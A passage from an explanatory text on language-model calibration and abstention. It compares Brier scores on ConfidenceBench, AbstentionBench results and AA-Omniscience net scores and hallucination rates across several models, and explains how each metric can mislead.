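Still, stated confidence can be quite good. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the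 stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both scoring 0.103 (lower is better). A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, so more reasoning helped only up to the standard setting. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

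Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A calibrated prediction at probability $p$ has an expected score of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25, so only scores above 0.25, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367, prove miscalibration.

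### Declining to answer

Selective prediction for language models is called abstention. The model should decline to respond when it lacks an answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Additional reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped.

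AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and scores models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so refusals are not penalised. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed the easiest questions, listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

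Models with similar net scores can behave very differently. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. Gemini is preferable if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

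The hallucination rate is misleading by itself, because a model can lower it by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate (1%) in an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the later ranking (4%), but it answered at most 48% of the questions correctly, since it was outside the top three by net score.

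A newer model may abstain less often than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.
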